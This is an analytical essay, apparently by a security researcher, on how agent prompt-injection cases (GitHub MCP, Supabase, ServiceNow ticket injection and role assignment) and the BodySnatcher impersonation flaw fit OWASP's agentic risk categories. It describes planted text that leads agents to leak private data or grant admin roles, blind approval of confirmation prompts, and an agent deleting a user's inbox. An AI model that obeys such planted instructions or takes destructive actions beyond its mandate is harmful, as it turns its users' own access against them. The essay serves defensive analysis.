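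However, the emphasis on sequence is slightly misleading. The developer at Supabase asked for a list of tickets. The developer's permissions allowed the agent's query on `integration_tokens`, but the query had nothing to do with that request. A program that compared each call with the request could have stopped the agent at that query, before any sequence was complete. An attacker who wants a payment needs only one call, so ASI02 has to cover single calls made for the wrong purpose as well as harmful combinations.

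A more serious weakness is that ASI02 is so broad that a match gives little information about an exploit. According to Claw Times, OWASP's review of incidents from the first quarter of 2026 assigns ASI02 to a breach of Mexican government agencies that exposed about 150 GB of tax and voter data. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude and related tools to automate reconnaissance and exploit development. They instructed the AI themselves, so that part of the operation involved no confused deputy. If a company files both this breach and the GitHub leak under ASI02, the label doesn't show that the agent in the GitHub leak was working for the victim, which is the most important fact about that case.

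### The argument for identity and privilege abuse

The case for ASI03 is that each attacker got the data only by using someone else's authority. The service could not tell whether a request reflected the attacker's wishes or the user's. The theft would appear in its logs as the action of the victim or the victim's agent, much as it would after an impersonation.

Microsoft summarises ASI03 as the exploitation of "delegated trust, inherited credentials, or role chains" to gain unauthorised access or actions. All three cases fit that wording, because the users had delegated trust to their agents and the attacker lacked authorisation for the access, even if the user had it.

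The slides by Sotiropoulos give less support for placing the exploits under ASI03. They sum up the category as an agent that inherits "more authority than it should have", where "should" could refer to what the user meant to grant or to what the task needed. Invariant's user meant to connect the whole account, so on the first reading the agent had no excess authority. On the second it had far too much, because fixing pacman's issues needed access to only one repository. The slides lean towards the first reading, since they explain the risk through credentials that nobody meant to forward, whereas in the three demonstrations the credential stayed with the agent that was supposed to have it.

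Treating any use of another person's authority as sufficient for ASI03 would also make the category too broad. An agent with tools almost always acts for someone, so almost every indirect prompt injection that triggered a tool would qualify, including EchoLeak, the Microsoft Copilot leak that OWASP's tracker leaves out of ASI03. The category would then no longer distinguish flaws in how a company manages credentials from cases where a model followed injected instructions.

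One could reply that OWASP allows categories to overlap, and that a category is useful if it leads a company to a remedy that works. By that standard, the GitHub leak supports ASI03 most strongly, because the user could have chosen a token limited to the pacman repository. The Supabase exploit supports it less, because the server offered no table-level role, and the ticket test supports it least.

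All three cases fit ASI02 without stretching its definition. They fit ASI03 only if the agent's authority is measured against the task. That seems the better measure for an agent that reads strangers' text, since a user who grants broad access for convenience isn't choosing to give all of it to anyone who files a bug report. But this is an interpretation of ASI03, and the demonstrations can't show that OWASP's volunteers intended it.

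### The role assignment at ServiceNow

One result fits ASI03 more directly than any of the documented leaks. In its November 2025 post, AppOmni reports that Costello used more complex planted text to make an agent give a malicious user the admin role. Copying a ticket leaves the access rules as they were, but this changes them:

`before:  allow(attacker, read, INC0000001) = no`

`after:   allow(attacker, read, INC0000001) = yes`

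Disconnecting the agent would no longer help, because the company would have to find and revoke the new role. The new role is a case of privilege escalation, which OWASP's description of ASI03 explicitly mentions.

The agent's own part was still tool misuse, because it used the administrator's right to grant roles. The case therefore belongs under ASI02 if classified by cause and ASI03 if classified by result, and a careful report would list both.

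The evidence is thin, though, because AppOmni describes the role assignment in a single sentence. AppOmni's January 2026 post about a separate flaw documents a role assignment in full, which confirms that one of ServiceNow's own agents could make such a change. But the attacker in that case had impersonated the administrator and could answer the agent's requests for confirmation. In an injection attack, those requests would have gone to the real administrator. The January post therefore makes the November claim more plausible but doesn't show that a planted ticket could assign a role without the administrator noticing.

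The role assignment is the clearest example of ASI03 but the least documented of the results discussed here, so it is a weak basis for classifying the whole ServiceNow case.

### Inter-agent communication

The ServiceNow test involved two agents, so it could also belong under ASI07, insecure communication between agents. Sotiropoulos illustrates that category with messages that an attacker can spoof, alter or replay because the agents don't check who sent them or whether they are intact. In the slides' example, an attacker registers a fake agent with a copied description, and the other agents accept it and send it their coordination messages.

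Both agents in Costello's test were genuine, and AppOmni describes no interference with the messages between them. If the agents had signed them, the signatures would have been valid and the stolen text would still have reached INC0000002.

The broader wording in the slides' overview of the list fits better. It includes a lack of "semantic validation" (checking whether a message's content makes sense) and lists goal manipulation among the results. The categorising agent's need for help came from a stranger's ticket, and Costello describes no point at which the platform checked whether the administrator's task required a second agent. Such a check would have given good grounds for refusing the second agent, since categorising a ticket doesn't require copying another ticket into it.

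That one clause makes ASI07 a reasonable secondary label for the ServiceNow test. A company that treated it as the main label might invest in encryption and authentication between its agents, neither of which would have prevented the leak.

### What one successful run can prove

One successful demonstration is enough to prove that an attack path exists. Invariant's run in May 2025 showed that a planted issue can get past GitHub's permissions, Claude's training and the confirmation prompts. The salary was invented, but that doesn't affect this result.

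It can't show how often the path works. The three demonstrations come with no public success rates. Suppose that an attack worked on the first and only try. A true success rate of 5% would produce that result one time in twenty, so at the 95% confidence level the rate could lie anywhere between 5% and 100%. Now suppose the researchers tried 20 wordings and published the one that worked. A rate of about 0.26% per attempt would then produce at least one success one time in twenty:

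`1 − (1 − 0.0026)^20 ≈ 0.05`

The published accounts are compatible with both explanations. Researchers also have little reason to publish failed attacks, so we couldn't estimate what share of products or models is vulnerable even from a long list of successful demonstrations.

Still less can a demonstration show how many people have lost data. A rough estimate of the losses would multiply five quantities:

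`losses = exposed agents × P(planted) × P(read) × P(obeyed) × P(not stopped)`

The researchers planted the text and made sure that an agent read it, which sets the second and third terms to one. They showed that the last two terms can be greater than zero. They did not measure the number of exposed agents or the chance that a real attacker would try.

The three accounts also differ in how closely an outsider can check them:

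| Case | What the researchers published | Support from others |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | The planted issue, the pull request and a full trace of the agent's calls | A member of the public reproduced the attack in August 2025 |
| Supabase | The planted message and the steps of the attack | Supabase accepted the setup as realistic |
| ServiceNow | The approximate wording of the planted text and the platform's internal steps | ServiceNow confirmed that agents behave this way |

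The GitHub case is the best documented. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner left the public repository online and linked to the trace, so readers can follow the agent from the list of issues to the leak. AppOmni says only that its planted text was "along the following lines", so readers can't tell how much work the exact wording took. ServiceNow partly makes up for this by confirming the two features the attack depends on, agent discovery and the use of the invoking user's rights, but its confirmation doesn't cover how readily a model follows planted instructions.

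### The researchers' commercial interests

All three demonstrations come from security companies, and two of the accounts also advertise a remedy. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner write that Invariant's own analyser found the GitHub flow, then recommend the company's Guardrails and MCP-scan products and invite readers to apply for early access.

The link is closer at AppOmni, where the finding and the product launch were one campaign. Costello writes in the November post that he built AgentGuard, the product the post recommends. AppOmni's launch announcement says that Costello "revealed today" how attackers can recruit ServiceNow's agents, and that the new features stop these threats. Existing customers got the features at no extra cost, so AppOmni stood to gain mainly by attracting new ones.

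These interests give a company reason to choose dramatic results, to call a design problem a critical vulnerability and to play down free remedies such as a narrower token. They are a poor reason to doubt that the attacks happened, because the platforms had the opposite interest and didn't deny them. Claims that only the seller makes, such as Invariant's statement that many detectors miss the attack, deserve more caution.

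OWASP has an interest in presenting its list as urgent. In their launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues write of the incidents behind the categories that "these are not theoretical risks" but the experience of the first organisations to adopt agents. But the examples include Invariant's demonstration, which exploited real software but had no actual victim.

### Similar findings in other products

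Other researchers have reported the pattern elsewhere, so the three cases probably don't depend on some peculiarity of GitHub, Supabase or ServiceNow. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner cite a similar attack, reported by the security company Legit Security, on GitLab Duo, the AI assistant of GitHub's competitor GitLab. Their comparison is one sentence long and doesn't mention whose credentials GitLab Duo used, so it is better evidence that injection attacks occur on other platforms than that confused-deputy exploits do.

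More examples came up in July 2025, when programmers discussed the Supabase exposure on the forum Hacker News. A representative of Tramlines, a company that had examined several MCP servers, said it had found a similar exploit in the official server of Neon, another database provider. Willison replied that it looked like exactly the same vulnerability, because a developer could set up Neon's server to read and write. Tramlines also pointed to a finding about Shortwave, an email program with an AI assistant. One participant had written about a similar Supabase case some months before General Analysis did, which suggests the weakness wasn't hard to find.

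Another participant complained that nobody had cared about Heroku's MCP server "getting exploited". The comment links to another post by Tramlines, not to news of a break-in at Heroku, which runs applications for other companies. The reports on Neon, Heroku and Shortwave therefore all come from Tramlines. They show that the same kind of attack applies to several products, but they aren't three independent confirmations.

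The GitLost test of July 2026 is better evidence that the pattern has lasted, because a different company ran it on a newer product. However, its agent held an organisation's permissions rather than an individual user's.

### The search for a confirmed attack

The participants in the Hacker News discussion were already puzzled that they knew of no real attacks. Willison thought too few people used MCP servers for attackers to target them, and expected this to change soon. If he was right, confirmed attacks should have followed as agents spread. Another participant suggested that the people most likely to give an agent full access were the least likely to keep the records that would reveal an intrusion, in which case attacks might already have been happening unnoticed and could continue that way.

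Such attacks should appear in OWASP's review of the first quarter of 2026, which describes a "clear transition from theoretical risks to real-world exploitation", as quoted in Claw Times. Claw Times lists eight incidents, several of which involved real harm. Besides the Mexican breach, attackers exploited a flaw in Flowise, a tool for building agents, that let them run their own code through its MCP configuration. An agent working within OpenClaw deleted the contents of a user's inbox, which Claw Times attributes to excessive autonomy rather than an attacker. Meta's internal agent exposed data because of a privilege or configuration failure.

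GrafanaGhost, an indirect prompt injection against the AI features of Grafana, which companies use to monitor their systems, is the nearest match to the three demonstrations. Claw Times says that a route for getting data out "was found", but doesn't say that anyone used it to steal data. None of the eight short descriptions in Claw Times combines a real attacker, planted text and an agent that used its user's credentials against that user.

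The list therefore neither clearly supports Willison's July 2025 prediction nor provides much evidence against it. Attackers plainly target software for agents, and they use agents in their own operations. But the public evidence for exploits in which a stranger's text turns a user's own access against them still comes mainly from researchers' tests. Real thefts of this kind may be missing from the public record because they leave few traces.

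### Two cases in which identity failed

Unlike the demonstrations, some attacks did involve somebody posing as another person. In the theft from the trading agent AIXBT, an intruder broke into the agent's control panel and sent it prompts from there. The failure was in letting the intruder in, not in the agent confusing a stranger's text with its operator's instructions, since the prompts arrived through the operator's own panel.

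ServiceNow supplies a closer comparison, because the second case involves the same platform and an agent of the same name as the ticket test. AppOmni's January 2026 post describes a flaw it calls BodySnatcher, which let an outsider with no account act as any ServiceNow user whose email address they knew. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker contacted an interface through which outside chatbots and agents send messages to ServiceNow. It accepted a fixed secret that was the same for every customer.
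2. The attacker gave an administrator's email address. ServiceNow linked the conversation to that administrator's account without asking for a password or a second factor.
3. The attacker called an internal routine that starts agents, and told the record-management agent to create a new user and give it the admin role.
4. The agent asked for confirmation. The attacker could not see the question, but waited eight to ten seconds and sent "Please proceed", then did the same again for the role.
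5. The attacker reset the new user's password through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logged in.

ServiceNow's own advisory supports AppOmni's finding. As quoted in The Hacker News (2026), it says the flaw could let an unauthenticated user impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. ServiceNow credited Costello and, on 30 October 2025, a week after AppOmni's report, fixed most of the installations it hosts. Neither The Hacker News nor the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, gives any sign that attackers used the flaw. ServiceNow treated this flaw as a vulnerability to patch, but called the behaviour in the ticket test intended.

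BodySnatcher and the ticket test have the same answers to the first two of the four questions. In both, the agent stayed within the administrator's rights, and the attacker gained access they had lacked. They differ in who started the session.

| | Ticket test | BodySnatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the session? | The administrator | The attacker, in the administrator's name |
| Where did the harmful instruction arrive? | In a ticket the agent read | As the user's own request |
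| Who could answer an approval prompt? | The administrator | The attacker |
| Did the agent's calls match the user's apparent request? | No | Yes |
| Would a second login factor have helped? | No | Yes |

Controls that work against a confused deputy can therefore fail against an impersonator. In BodySnatcher, the tool that created records was set to require approval, but the attacker gave that approval. A program that compared the agent's calls with the request would have found no mismatch, because the request also came from the attacker. Either control could have caught the attack in the ticket test, where the agent's calls differed from what the user had requested. Conversely, AppOmni says that a second factor would have stopped the BodySnatcher attack at the impersonation stage, but it would not have protected an administrator who had logged in properly and then opened a malicious ticket.

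BodySnatcher is clearer evidence for ASI03 than any of the three demonstrations, because ServiceNow mistook one person for another. But AppOmni judged that without an agent, the attacker could have done little more than send support staff a message in an administrator's name. The agent could create records in any table, which let the attacker take control of the whole installation. The official record likewise classifies the flaw as CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges, rather than as a failure to check who was calling.

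BodySnatcher is also a better example of ASI07 than the ticket test. ServiceNow added the faulty connection so that outside agents could communicate with its own, and the shared secret let anyone pose as one of them. Proper authentication between the agents would have stopped the attack at its first step.
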